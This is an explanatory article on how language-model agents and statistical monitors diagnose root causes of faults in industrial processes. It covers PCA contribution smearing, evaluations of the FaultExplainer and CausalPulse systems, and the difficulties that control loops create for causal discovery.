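# Reliability and verification of language-model agents for root-cause analysis in industrial process monitoring

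## What is a language-model agent asked to do in a plant?

Industrial process monitoring means continuously watching a chemical plant, refinery, power station or production line through its instruments to catch abnormal operation early and find its cause. Finding the cause is called root-cause analysis. Engineers and operators start from readings that look wrong and trace the disturbance back to its root cause, the earliest fault whose removal would stop it, such as a sticking valve or a drifting sensor. Since about 2024, researchers have been giving parts of this work to large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, and connecting them to plant data and diagnostic software.

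### Sensors, loops, alarms and the operator

A continuous plant runs mostly under automatic control. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows, liquid levels and compositions. A control loop compares one of these measurements with a target, called the setpoint, and adjusts something, usually a valve, to reduce the difference. The position of that valve is a manipulated variable.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated plant with the usual layers of control loops, alarms and safety interlocks, but small enough to follow easily. The plant turns isopropanol into acetone in a heated reactor and purifies the product in a distillation column. Eight control loops run it, including one that holds the reactor pressure by venting hydrogen. Each of the 22 alarms goes off when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. A separate safety system has eleven interlocks, which automatically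 take protective actions such as cutting the heating. Six of them also stop the plant.

An operator responds to alarms before an interlock stops the plant, and production with it. The response may be something a control loop cannot do, such as starting a standby pump. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) notes that control-room operators still handle most abnormal situations once a disturbance has gone beyond what the automatic layers assume. They also have to recognise upsets that will correct themselves and leave those alone. According to *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025), operators do this by comparing live data with past trends and their own experience of the plant. They also use procedures, alarm logs, control logic and piping and instrumentation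 diagrams (P&IDs), which show how equipment, pipes, valves and sensors connect. They often work under time pressure, and one symptom may have several possible causes that need different responses.

Alarms are supposed to make this easier. According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. The standard example of alarms failing to meet these requirements is the accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm upset several units, and staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. Meanwhile, pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbon into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon escaped and exploded. HSE's *The explosion and fires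 at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several failures, including too many alarms, control-panel graphics that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

### Detection, identification and diagnosis

Detection establishes that something is wrong, identification establishes which variables are involved, and diagnosis establishes the cause. Usage varies: *Latent Variable Models in the Era of Industrial Big Data* (2022), for instance, uses "fault identification" for sorting a fault into a known type, and counts everything after detection as diagnosis. There is less disagreement that finding the cause is the hard part. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) describes it as "considerably more challenging" than detecting the fault.

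The acetone plant shows why. In a test by Vyas and Mercangöz, the valve that vents hydrogen from the reactor lost capacity over ten minutes, until it could open only a fifth of the way. A statistical monitor confirmed an anomaly 8.5 minutes after the fault began (detection), and the reactor pressure and the vent flow stood out among the readings (identification). If nobody acts, the plant stops almost three hours after the fault because the liquid level is too high in the reboiler, the heated vessel at the bottom of the distillation column. The safety system probably connects the two. It cuts the heating when reactor pressure is high, so less isopropanol reacts, and the unreacted isopropanol, the heavier component, collects at the bottom of the column. An operator who arrives at that point finds the most prominent alarm at the far end of the plant from the fault, and draining the reboiler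 would lower the liquid level without fixing the valve.

A different fault leads to the same reboiler trip. If the reactor's pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, the control loop responds by holding the vent too far closed, and the real pressure climbs. Both disturbances begin around the reactor pressure and end in the reboiler, but one requires work on a valve and the other on a sensor. This pair was among the most common sources of wrong first guesses when Vyas and Mercangöz tested several diagnostic methods on early readings.

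### Process, instrument or data path

Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, puts the general problem in one line. The value that reaches the software is

y = D(h(x) + b + n)

where x is the real quantity, h the way the instrument measures it, b the instrument's bias, n its noise, and D everything that happens to the number between the instrument and the screen. A strange reading can come from a change in any of these terms.

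| Cause | What has changed | Typical trace | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process change | The quantity itself | A shift or ramp no faster than the equipment allows, with ordinary noise | Adjust or repair the process |
| Instrument fault | The sensor's bias, noise or output | A step or drift in bias, growing noise, a stuck or saturated reading | Recalibrate or replace the sensor |
| Data-path corruption | The value in transit | Isolated spikes, exact repeats of earlier data, zeros, gaps | Repair the link and distrust that stretch of data |

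Operators sometimes change production rates on purpose, so not every process change is a fault. Data-path corruption changes the recorded data but not the plant itself. Mistaking one cause for another can send a technician to a working sensor, lead operators to correct a disturbance that never happened, or cause someone to dismiss a real event as bad data.

Some of these confusions cannot be resolved from one sensor by any method. A ten-centimetre rise in a tank's level produces the same readings as a ten-centimetre rise in the sensor's bias while the level stays constant. Physical knowledge helps a little, because a pump can fill the tank only so fast, and a faster jump must come from something other than the process. This check does not catch a slow drift. In trials on a simulated tank and a simulated heated vessel, Klymenko's detectors noticed 207 sensor drifts from a single channel, but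 attributed only 2 to the instrument and 176 to process changes. With a second channel that measured the rate of change independently, they attributed 198 of 213 correctly. A language model reading only that one sensor's history has the same limit, however much it reasons. It needs another measurement or some fact about the plant.

### The Tennessee Eastman Process

Plants rarely publish their faults, so much of the research runs on a simulated one. Downs and Vogel (1993), in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem*, described a process in which gases react to form two liquid products, G and H, in reactions that give off heat:

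A + C + D → G

A + C + E → H

Two side reactions make by-products. The plant has five main units: a reactor, a condenser, a vapour-liquid separator, a compressor that returns unreacted gas to the reactor, and a stripper that purifies the product. Because of this recycling, a disturbance in one unit can travel through the others and return. The plant has 41 measured variables and 12 manipulated ones. In Alhazmi's version, the manipulated variables are eleven valve positions and the speed of the reactor's agitator. The simulation shuts down if the reactor's pressure exceeds 3,000 kPa, its temperature exceeds 175 °C, or the liquid level in a vessel goes outside its limits.

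The faults are built into the program, and a researcher switches them on. Some are sudden steps, such as a loss of pressure in a feed line. Others are random variations in a feed's temperature or composition, a slow drift in the reaction rates, or a cooling-water valve that sticks. The original program has 20 faults. *FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) counts 21, of which 15 have a known root cause. *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model* (Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali, 2015) added eight more random variations. The control loops keep running during a fault and can hide it. For example, in the recordings that *LaplaceDiag* (2026) uses, which are sampled every three minutes, the controller compensates for a loss of feed pressure by changing a valve command.

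The benchmark is respectable, since Downs and Vogel modelled it on a real process, but it leaves out much of what makes diagnosis hard. None of the faults with a stated cause is a sensor fault or data-path corruption, so a method can do well on the standard set without checking whether the readings are correct. The benchmark also doesn't include incomplete maintenance logs or a technician who can be sent to inspect the equipment. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that conventional fault-detection benchmarks need not include standby equipment, alarm handling, rules on who may do what, or independent interlocks, all of which shape what an operator can do.

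The revised program can also output quantities that ordinary plants don't measure, such as the partial pressure of each gas in the reactor and composition readings without delay or noise. A study that gives these to a diagnostic method makes the task easier than it would be in a real plant. Bathelt and colleagues also found that, in the old code, the course of the random disturbances depended on which numerical solver the researcher picked. Earlier results remain valid, but two groups that simulated the same fault may have had different data.

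### What makes it an agent, and the three roles

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when it can also choose and call tools, such as a database query, a statistical test or a simulation, and use the results to decide on the next step. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists the same elements (model decisions, tool use and feedback from the environment) and distinguishes agents, which select their own next action, from fixed workflows, in which a programmer has set the order of the steps. Agents suit the investigation of a plant disturbance because each finding can change what needs to be checked next. However, their steps can vary from run to run, so the same alarm may lead to two different investigations.

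A model may be asked to carry out the investigation. In *S2S-FDD* (2026), the prompt describes the process, the available sensors and the known faults, and states in words how the readings differ from their predicted values. The model must decide whether this is enough to identify the fault and, if not, call a tool that returns detailed data for the sensors it specifies.

In other systems, a conventional statistical or physics-based diagnostic model, called a specialist, has already produced an answer. The language model doesn't have to detect anything itself, but it combines the specialist's answer with other evidence and makes the final diagnosis. Kim (2026) studied this arrangement on the Tennessee Eastman Process in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*. The language model received a numerical summary of a run and the specialist's predicted fault class, which could be wrong, and then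 gave the final label. In a real control room, the input might also include an alarm, a maintenance record and a technician's note.

The most limited task is to explain a finding that other software has already made. In Khan and colleagues' system, a statistical monitor raises the alarm and picks out the six variables that contributed most to it. The language model then writes a report on what has changed and how the effects spread through the plant. The report also goes beyond explanation by proposing root causes. These come from the model, which readers may miss if they take the report for a commentary on the monitor's output. Because its inputs are fixed in advance, the system is closer to a workflow than to an agent in the strict sense.

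Some projects also let the model propose corrective actions, as Gill and colleagues did for a clogged pipe in a simulated mixing module. Those actions still depend on a judgment about what is wrong.

### What engineers hope to gain

With a language-model agent, operators could ask questions in ordinary language and get answers that mention valves and feeds instead of a contribution score. Gill and colleagues also cite a shortage of experienced operators as a reason to use one. The larger hope is that an agent could diagnose faults that a conventional classifier was not trained on. Such a classifier learns from labelled recordings, and Khan and colleagues note that it often labels a new fault "unknown" and gives no useful explanation. A language model is trained on text that covers a lot of general chemical engineering, so it may be able to infer the cause of a new fault from the pattern of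 deviations.

A fault that is absent from the training data may be one that engineers can describe but have never recorded, or one that nobody has thought of. *S2S-FDD* aims to diagnose faults without training examples, but its prompt still includes descriptions of the known faults. That would already be valuable to a plant in the first situation. The second is harder. Khan and colleagues tried to imitate it by leaving the list of 15 causes out of the prompt. However, the process and its faults have been in print since 1993, and a model's training text may well have included them, so success on this test is weaker evidence than it looks.

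### Three questions to ask of an answer

In a simulation, researchers can easily check whether a model named the right cause, because they introduced the fault themselves. Whether the evidence supports that cause is a separate question. In one of the Tennessee Eastman cases that Khan and colleagues report, the real fault was a varying feed temperature. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, named a slow drift in the reaction rates as the cause, and its explanation covered all six deviations it had been given. The explanation was coherent, but those six variables had no direct connection with the real fault. GPT-4o, an older model, named a loss of feed A, although the flow of feed A had risen by 44%. An engineer with the same six numbers could have caught only GPT-4o's error. A model that picks from a list of 15 causes will also sometimes be right by luck, and an accuracy score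 counts that as a success.

A person also has to be able to check the answer in time. In the acetone plant, an unattended failure of the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column stops production in about seven minutes, while the biased pressure sensor takes more than three hours to do so. A two-page argument citing twelve trends might work well for the sensor fault but take too long to check during the pump failure. Published tests so far provide little evidence on whether operators can check a diagnosis in time. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the agent was deciding, and Alhazmi allowed a fixed three minutes before an accepted action took effect, with no operator reading the diagnosis first.

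## How does an agent get from an alarm to a named cause?

After an alarm, an agent's language model usually works only with what earlier software has selected for it. Two published systems are documented in enough detail to follow stage by stage. In FaultExplainer, Khan and colleagues' system for the Tennessee Eastman Process, a statistical monitor picks six variables and a language model proposes what could have changed them. In *CausalPulse*, Shyalika, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) describe a system they are deploying on a Bosch production line. Its language model plans the investigation, and other programs rank the causes.

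### From 53 readings to an alarm

FaultExplainer appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in the journal *Computers & Chemical Engineering* in August 2025. Its monitor uses principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method for data in which many variables move together, as they do in most plants. When the feed rate goes up, for example, several flows, pressures and valve positions change with it. PCA finds a small number of these joint movements that account for most of the variation in normal operation.

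The software first standardises each of the 53 variables. It subtracts the normal mean and divides by the normal standard deviation, so that a value of 4 means four standard deviations above normal. From n standardised readings, stacked in a matrix X, it calculates the covariance matrix

S = XᵀX / (n − 1)

The eigenvectors of S are the principal components, the directions in which the variables tend to move together. Each eigenvalue λ is the normal variance along its direction. Khan and colleagues kept enough components to cover 90% of the variance. For a new reading x, the score tᵢ = pᵢᵀx measures how far the plant has moved along component pᵢ. The monitor combines the scores of the a components it has kept into one number, Hotelling's T²:

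T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₐ²/λₐ

Because of the division by λ, a movement raises T² more if the plant normally moves little in that direction. The alarm limit comes from the F distribution:

limit = [a(n − 1)(n + 1) / n(n − a)] × F_α(a, n − a)

Here α is the accepted chance that a normal reading exceeds the limit. Khan and colleagues set α at 1%. To avoid false alarms, the system waits until six readings in a row are over the limit. Khan and colleagues put the chance of this in normal operation at 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion, assuming that successive readings are independent. But readings taken three minutes apart in a plant full of large vessels are not independent. One slow, harmless swing can keep T² high for six readings, so false alarms must be far more common than one in a trillion. The rule also delays the alarm until at least 15 minutes after the first high reading, while the pump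 failure in Vyas and Mercangöz's acetone plant stops production in about seven minutes.

Khan and colleagues ran the monitor on recordings of the 15 faults with a known cause, and it detected 11. It missed both disturbances to the temperature of feed D (a step and a random variation), a step in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, and a sticking valve for the condenser's cooling water, so the language model had no alarm to explain in those four cases.

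### From six variables to a cause

After an alarm, the software calculates how much each variable contributed to T². The contribution of variable j is

CONTⱼ = xⱼ × (t₁pⱼ₁/λ₁ + t₂pⱼ₂/λ₂ + … + tₐpⱼₐ/λₐ)

where pⱼᵢ is the weight of variable j in component i. The contributions of all 53 variables add up to T², so this is a simple form of attribution. The six variables with the largest contributions go into the prompt with their current values, their normal means and the percentage changes. The prompt also describes the plant's units and streams and states which variables are measured and which ones the control system adjusts.

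Percentages are an odd choice here because the monitor works in standard deviations. A 2% change in a tightly controlled pressure can be much more unusual than a 20% change in a valve that moves all day, and the prompt does not show the difference. For a later test on the same process, Kim stored each variable's standard deviation as well as its mean from 50 runs of normal operation.

Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o1-preview for three likely causes of each detected fault, both with and without the list of 15 known causes in the prompt. With the list, both models ranked the right cause first when the pipe supplying feed C lost pressure. The flow of the combined A and C feed had fallen by 8.9% although the control system had raised the valve command by 13.1%, and the pressures in the reactor, separator and stripper had fallen by 3 to 4%. A flow that falls while its valve opens suggests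 a supply problem, and both explanations made this connection.

The table gives the results for all 15 faults when the prompt included the list. The last column shows the average score for picking causes from the list at random.

| Outcome | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detected by the monitor | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Accepted cause among the three | 7 | 9 | 4.1 |
| Accepted cause in first place | 4 | 5 | 1.5 |
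| Exact cause in first place | 2 | 3 | 0.7 |

Khan and colleagues highlight the second row. They counted a cause as correct if the six variables could not distinguish it from the real one, for instance a random variation in a feed's composition instead of a step change. That is fair to the models, but the difference can matter for the repair. When the valve for the reactor's cooling water was sticking, both models ranked a change in the water's inlet temperature first, which counted as correct. A technician who followed this ranking would have checked the water supply and found it normal.

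GPT-4o's seven successes are also weaker evidence than they seem. It listed a loss of feed A among its three causes for all eleven faults, so it was bound to succeed on the one fault that was a loss of feed A. With hindsight, one can choose three causes that would score seven if given for every fault, without looking at any data: a varying composition of the A, B and C feed, a change in the reactor's cooling-water temperature, and a change in the condenser's cooling-water temperature. o1-preview did better, but only by two faults out of eleven, which is thin evidence. Much stronger models have since superseded both, so these counts reflect an early stage of this research.

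Khan and colleagues judged that, without the list, each model found the correct cause or a related one for eight of the eleven faults. Counting related causes is generous, especially when answers are vague. GPT-4o suggested some form of feed composition change for six of the eleven faults and a control system malfunction for four.

Some of the explanations contained hallucinations, statements that sounded plausible but had no support in the data or the chemistry. In one case, the cause was a rise in the share of the inert component B in a feed, but GPT-4o proposed a higher reactor pressure or flow rate and argued that the higher flow carried more B into the reactor. Khan and colleagues call this link nonsensical, because the reading for B already describes what flows into the reactor. GPT-4o still counted all six deviations as explained. o1-preview identified the increase in B and correctly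 explained that the control system had opened the purge valve about 21% further to remove it.

Without the list, neither model recognised the slow drift in the reaction rates. Component D had fallen by 18% in the purge gas, and both models concluded that the plant was short of D. GPT-4o added that the shortage could raise the reactor pressure, but gave no reason.

Khan and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the variables PCA chose, including the case in which o1-preview mistook variation in feed C's temperature for a drift in the reaction rates. This may overstate PCA's role, because feed C enters Downs and Vogel's plant through the stripper, and the six chosen variables included the stripper's temperature and steam flow. PCA also has a more basic weakness, which appears even with two sensors.

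### Why contributions can mislead

Take two thermometers in the same vessel, whose standardised readings normally rise and fall together. Their first principal component is (1, 1)/√2, the direction in which both rise equally. Now suppose that the first thermometer develops a bias of 4 while the vessel stays at its normal temperature. The reading is (4, 0). Its projection onto the component is (2, 2), the closest point at which the two thermometers agree, and this leaves a residual of (2, −2). The squared length of the residual is called the squared prediction error, or SPE:

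SPE = 2² + (−2)² = 8

The squared prediction error (SPE) measures how far a reading departs from the usual pattern of correlations, and PCA monitors often use it alongside T². Suppose a one-component PCA model monitors two thermometers that normally agree, and one develops a bias of 4. Each thermometer then contributes 4 to the SPE, so their contributions don't show which one is faulty. Engineers call this effect smearing. A larger fault doesn't help, because a bias of 40 raises each contribution to 400.

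A healthy sensor can even receive a larger contribution than the faulty one. *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (Alcala and Qin, 2008) gives an example with a single residual direction and three variables with weights p̃₁, p̃₂ and p̃₃. If sensor 3 has a fault of size f, the contribution of each variable i is p̃ᵢ²p̃₃²f². If healthy sensor 1 has a larger weight than sensor 3, it therefore always receives a larger contribution than sensor 3.

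FaultExplainer doesn't use SPE, so it can miss a biased thermometer. If the correlation between the two thermometers is 0.9, the variance along their first component is 1.9, and the biased reading gives a T² of 8/1.9, or 4.2. With 500 normal readings and one component, the limit from FaultExplainer's formula is about 6.7, so there would be no alarm, even though the SPE of 8 is 80 times its normal average. T² largely misses this kind of fault because it measures only the part of the reading on which the two thermometers agree. SPE also detected more faults than T² when Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 faults in a process with six sensors (78.4% compared with 25.7%).

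If an alarm does go off, FaultExplainer's contribution formula is less prone to smearing than the squared residuals. It multiplies by the variable's own deviation from its normal mean, so a sensor that reads exactly that mean gets a contribution of zero. In the example, this would pick out the right thermometer. *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013) shows that some smearing remains. Suppose the vessel is slightly warm and both thermometers should read 1. With the same bias they read (5, 1), and the healthy thermometer's contribution is three times what it would be if the other one worked.

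All of this concerns sensor faults, which Van den Kerkhof and colleagues consider the simplest kind to isolate. A process fault moves many variables at once, and the variables it affects indirectly may deviate more than the one nearest to the fault. Control loops make the fault harder to isolate because they can shift the deviation from the disturbed variable to the valve that compensates for it. PCA describes which variables move together, but not which one moved first or why.

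### Remedies and their limits

Alcala and Qin proposed asking a different question about each variable: by how much would the SPE fall if this one reading were corrected? The answer is the reconstruction-based contribution,

RBCᵢ = x̃ᵢ² / c̃ᵢᵢ

where x̃ᵢ is the residual of variable i and c̃ᵢᵢ is the share of a change in that variable that PCA leaves in its residual. They proved that if one sensor is faulty and all other readings are at their means, no healthy sensor can have a larger value than the faulty one. In their simulation, for faults that SPE had detected, the largest reconstruction-based contribution to SPE belonged to the faulty sensor in 90.9% of cases. Ordinary contributions to SPE were right in 78.3%.

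The proof allows ties, and the two thermometers produce one. For both, c̃ᵢᵢ is 0.5, so both get 4/0.5 = 8. Lowering the first reading by 4 would make the thermometers agree, but so would raising the second by 4, so the two readings alone cannot show which thermometer is wrong. With a third thermometer in the vessel and readings of (4, 0, 0), the biased one stands out even in the ordinary contributions, which are 7.1, 1.8 and 1.8. In Klymenko's test on sensor drift, a second independent measurement also achieved what no analysis of a single channel could.

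The condition that all other readings must be at their means is also strict. Cartocci, Costante and colleagues (2022), in *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis*, note that it holds approximately for large faults, which are much bigger than the normal variation. For smaller faults, they accumulate evidence over time. At each reading, the sensor with the largest contribution gains 0.01 points and every other sensor loses 0.005, and the software declares a fault when a sensor reaches 0.2. In tests with recordings from a light aircraft with 18 sensors, this was particularly effective at reducing false alarms. Declaring a fault takes at least 20 readings, which is two seconds on the aircraft but would be an hour at one reading every three minutes.

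Reconstruction does not guarantee a correct diagnosis when two sensors fail together. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues simulated such failures and compared three contribution formulas with a simpler method that ranks variables by how many standard deviations each is from normal. The simpler method correctly isolated the faults more often than any of the formulas. Squared residuals did so in at most 7% of cases. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues advise using PCA to detect a fault and the plain deviations to locate it, unless engineers can give the principal components a clear physical meaning. A system like FaultExplainer could adopt this with a few lines of code.

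Another approach assumes that most faults affect few variables. The software adds a penalty that pushes small contributions to zero, which gives operators a shorter list of variables to check. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* that the penalty may keep the wrong variables when they are highly correlated. They therefore add what engineers know about the plant, such as which variables belong to the same unit or which ones the fault has certainly not affected. This located the faulty variables better in a simulation and on data from a coal-fired power station. *Root-KGD* (2024) similarly combines reconstruction-based contributions with a knowledge graph, a database of the plant's parts and the relations between them.

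Even a perfect ranking contains only measured variables. No sensor directly measures catalyst wear, for example, and the Tennessee Eastman Process doesn't measure the temperature of its feeds. The agent therefore has to infer the physical cause from the abnormal readings. FaultExplainer relies on the language model's knowledge of chemical engineering to do this, while CausalPulse uses an explicit causal graph.

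### CausalPulse: a plan, a graph and a ranking

Shyalika and colleagues developed CausalPulse with data from Bosch's plant in Anderson, South Carolina, which makes planar oxygen sensors. Eighteen robotic stations grind each part in a sequence of twelve steps, each with settings such as angle, depth and speed. Optical inspection and machine sensors supply 26 variables, including distances and angles on the part's surface. About 4% of production becomes scrap, costing roughly $15 million a year. Apart from repeated grinds, the parts move in one direction, so the order of the steps already rules out many causes, unlike in a chemical plant with recycle streams.

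An investigation starts with a question from an operator. A small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reads the question and the results so far, and plans which programs to run. Shyalika and colleagues call these programs agents, although most of them are fixed tools. A full investigation has four main steps:

1. A preprocessing program removes empty rows and columns, fills in missing values and converts categories into numbers.
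2. An anomaly detector checks the measurements. Depending on the data, it uses fixed tolerance limits, an isolation forest (a method that scores how easily a record can be separated from the others) or a model that combines sensor signals with camera images.
3. A causal discovery algorithm estimates a causal graph from the data, under rules written by experts. A machine setting may affect measurements at the same grinding stage or a later one. A measurement may affect only later measurements. The program discards any arrow that breaks these rules.
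4. A program called ProRCA traces the anomaly back through the graph and ranks the possible causes. Its score for a path combines how plausible the path is in the graph with how strongly the variables along it were disturbed.

*CausalTrace* (2025), a related agent for manufacturing, ranks causes in much the same way, by the strength of the effects along a path and the size of the sensor deviations.

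After each step, the language model reviews the plan. If the anomaly detector returns "normal", the model drops the search for a cause. If a suitable causal graph is already stored, the system can use it instead of estimating a new one. Finally, a recommender with fixed rules suggests what to inspect next, and the operator can accept or change the suggestion. With five variables and about a million samples, the whole process took about 53 seconds on a laptop, including 21 seconds for ProRCA.

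The language model's role here is very different from its role in FaultExplainer. The model chooses which programs to run, and ProRCA ranks the causes. A stronger model might produce better plans, but the same steps run on the same data would give the same ranking.

### What the 98% measures

Shyalika and colleagues report overall success rates of 98.73% on the Bosch data and 98.0% on Future Factories, a public dataset from a university line that assembles model rockets. These rates measure whether the system followed the expected procedure, not whether its diagnoses were correct.

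Before the test, the researchers defined nine workflows, each a sequence of programs suited to a type of question. They then compared the system's behaviour with the expected sequence on four criteria: planning (choosing the right steps), tool use (calling the right tools), self-reflection (skipping unnecessary steps or reusing earlier results) and collaboration (involving the right programs and passing results between them). A run could meet all four criteria and still name the wrong cause. In the root-cause stage for the Bosch data, 39 of 40 plans passed. All the Bosch rows together add up to 542 successes in 550 checks, or 98.5%, slightly below the printed figure.

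Procedure does matter, since an agent that skips the anomaly check or calls the wrong tool has little chance of a sound diagnosis. But one separate test comes closer to what a plant wants to know. The researchers inspected anomalies in the Bosch data by hand, listed the causes of each and compared their lists with ProRCA's ranking:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| A listed cause is in first place | 44% |
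| A listed cause is in the first two places | 65% |
| A listed cause is in the first three places or lower | 73% |
| Average share of ProRCA's causes that were on the list (precision) | 46% |
| Average share of listed causes that ProRCA found (recall) | 40% |

The top suggestion was therefore wrong for more than half of the anomalies, and for about a quarter of them the ranking contained no listed cause. In the first three rows, finding one listed cause counts as a success. One anomaly had three listed causes: the angle setting and the grind depth at step 3, and the grind depth at step 4. ProRCA ranked the angle at step 4 first and the depth at step 4 second. This counts as a success within two places, although the ranking included nothing from step 3.

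The 44% is best read as agreement with hand-made lists of suspicious changes. These lists contain the "immediate variables changed" at the time of the anomaly. A setting that changes at that moment may be the root cause, a consequence of something earlier, or a coincidence, so the figure may not measure whether the named root cause is correct. A stronger test would restore the suspected setting and see whether the defect disappears. Shyalika and colleagues give no comparable figure for the Future Factories data.

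In the short conference version of the work, from March 2026, Shyalika and colleagues make the broader claim that CausalPulse outperforms traditional baselines in interpretability, trustworthiness and operational utility. The longer paper compares CausalPulse with four other industrial assistants in a table of features, such as whether a system has a dashboard for operators, but the table does not measure any of these qualities.

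### How an error reaches the final answer

In both systems, each stage passes on its result without most of the underlying data, so later stages treat an early mistake as fact.

Errors can first enter during data cleaning. CausalPulse fills in missing values before it looks for anomalies. If a broken connection caused a gap, the filled-in value can look like an ordinary measurement, and the later programs are less likely to trace the problem to the data path. The final answer may then name a machine setting as the cause instead of the broken connection.

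When FaultExplainer misses an anomaly, it produces no report, so the operator has no diagnosis but at least no false one. When CausalPulse misses one, it tells an operator who has asked about a suspected problem that operation is normal, and the replanner cancels the steps that might have contradicted this. Accuracy figures can also easily leave out missed faults. o1-preview succeeded on nine of eleven faults, but on only nine of fifteen when missed faults are included.

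A false alarm can do more damage than a missed one because FaultExplainer's prompt requires three causes from a list of 15 that doesn't include normal operation. The language model has to choose, so it will build an explanation around whichever six variables happen to be largest. Kim's list of candidates for the same process includes normal operation, so the model can at least reject the alarm.

If the monitor selects the wrong variables, the explanation may still be coherent. Smearing can make the monitor list a healthy sensor and omit a relevant one. The language model then has to explain the healthy sensor's deviation without seeing the relevant sensor. Better reasoning can only partly make up for this, and it can make the wrong answer more convincing.

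In CausalPulse, the equivalent risk is an error in the causal graph. If the algorithm misses an arrow, ProRCA cannot follow that path, and the true cause may drop down the ranking or out of it. The expert rules remove many absurd arrows, but any arrow they wrongly forbid stays out of the graph even if the data strongly support it. A stored graph can also become outdated when engineers change the production line. In each case, the operator still receives a ranking with scores and paths, but it does not show which arrows are missing.

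Planning errors are rarer in the published tests but can end an investigation early. Shyalika and colleagues report that, on some ambiguous questions, the recommender answered before the root-cause analysis was complete. The operator then gets advice that isn't based on a diagnosis.

The language model can add an error at the last step, as GPT-4o did when it named the inflow of B as its own cause. It could also catch some earlier errors if it could go back to the data. When the actual fault was a drift in the reaction rates, o1-preview named a fall in the flow of feed D as the cause. The plant has a flow meter on that feed, but its reading was not among the six variables, and Khan and colleagues' design gave the model no way to request it.

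## Can causal discovery find what caused what in a controlled plant?

When an agent traces a fault through a causal graph, its accuracy depends on whether the graph's arrows are correct. Engineers can draw the arrows by hand, but this takes a long time in a plant with hundreds of instruments, so many systems estimate them from recorded data. This estimation, called causal discovery, relies on assumptions that often do not hold in plants. Control loops cause the most trouble because a good controller removes the correlations that the algorithms use.

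### What the algorithms look for

Many causal discovery algorithms either test variables for independence or search for the graph with the best score, as Mogensen, Rathsman and Nilsson explain in *Causal discovery in a complex industrial system* (2024).

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It tests each pair and removes the line if the two are independent, or become independent once some other variables are held constant. For example, if a feed rate affects a pressure only through a temperature, the feed rate adds no information about the pressure once the temperature is known, so PC removes the line between feed rate and pressure. The pattern of missing lines then determines the direction of some of the remaining lines. Others stay undirected because A → B → C and A ← B ← C imply the same independences. PC assumes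 that the graph has no cycles and that the data include every common cause of two variables. It also assumes faithfulness, which roughly means that a cause and its effect are always correlated. A variant called FCI allows for unmeasured common causes.

Greedy equivalence search (GES) gives each graph a score, for example

score = log-likelihood − (d/2) log n

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of samples. GES adds arrows as long as the score improves, then removes any that it can do without. It makes largely the same assumptions as PC and leaves the same arrows undirected.

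LiNGAM can orient every arrow, but it needs stronger assumptions. Its model is

x = Bx + e

where B contains the strengths of the direct effects and e the disturbances that enter at each variable. The effects must be linear and free of cycles, and the disturbances must be independent and not normally distributed. If A causes B, the part of B that A doesn't explain is then independent of A. A regression in the wrong direction leaves a remainder that still depends on the other variable. With normally distributed disturbances, the two directions look the same.

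Other methods use time. X "Granger-causes" Y if the past of X improves a forecast of Y that already uses Y's own past. Transfer entropy measures the same improvement without assuming that the relationship is linear:

TE(X → Y) = H(Yₜ | past Y) − H(Yₜ | past Y, past X)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about Y. Both methods can represent feedback, since a temperature can affect a valve now and the valve can affect the temperature a moment later. However, X can predict Y without affecting it, for example when an unmeasured disturbance reaches X before it reaches Y. PCMCI, another common algorithm, applies independence tests like PC's to time-lagged data.

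### How a healthy valve gets the blame

Consider a reactor with a cooling valve. Let D be the temperature rise that a disturbance, such as a warmer feed, would cause without control. V is the extra cooling from the valve, also in degrees, and T is the deviation that remains. A simple controller opens the valve in proportion to T:

T = D − V

V = KT

Substituting one equation into the other gives

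T = D/(1 + K)

V = KD/(1 + K)

With D = 10 and K = 9, the temperature moves by 1 and the valve by 9. A method that ranks variables by the size of their deviation puts the valve first, although the valve is working correctly. The actual cause, the warmer feed, may not be on the list, because many plants don't measure feed temperature. Better control makes the ranking worse, because the valve's deviation is K times the temperature's.

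Many monitors divide each deviation by the signal's normal standard deviation, but this is of limited help. Because V = KT, the valve's deviation and standard deviation are both K times the temperature's, so the two signals tie. A little recording noise makes the valve rank higher. If D normally has a standard deviation of 2 and the recorder adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both signals, the temperature is 1.9 standard deviations from normal and the valve is 4.8.

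Engineers can't rule out a valve fault without checking, because valves can stick. They need another measurement, such as the coolant flow, to see whether the valve followed the controller's signal.

Most industrial controllers also use integral action, which keeps moving the valve for as long as any deviation remains:

dV/dt = kT

The valve can stop moving only when T = 0, and then V = D = 10. After a short bump, the temperature returns to its setpoint and only the valve still shows a change. If the plant stores a reading every three minutes, the bump may occur between two readings.

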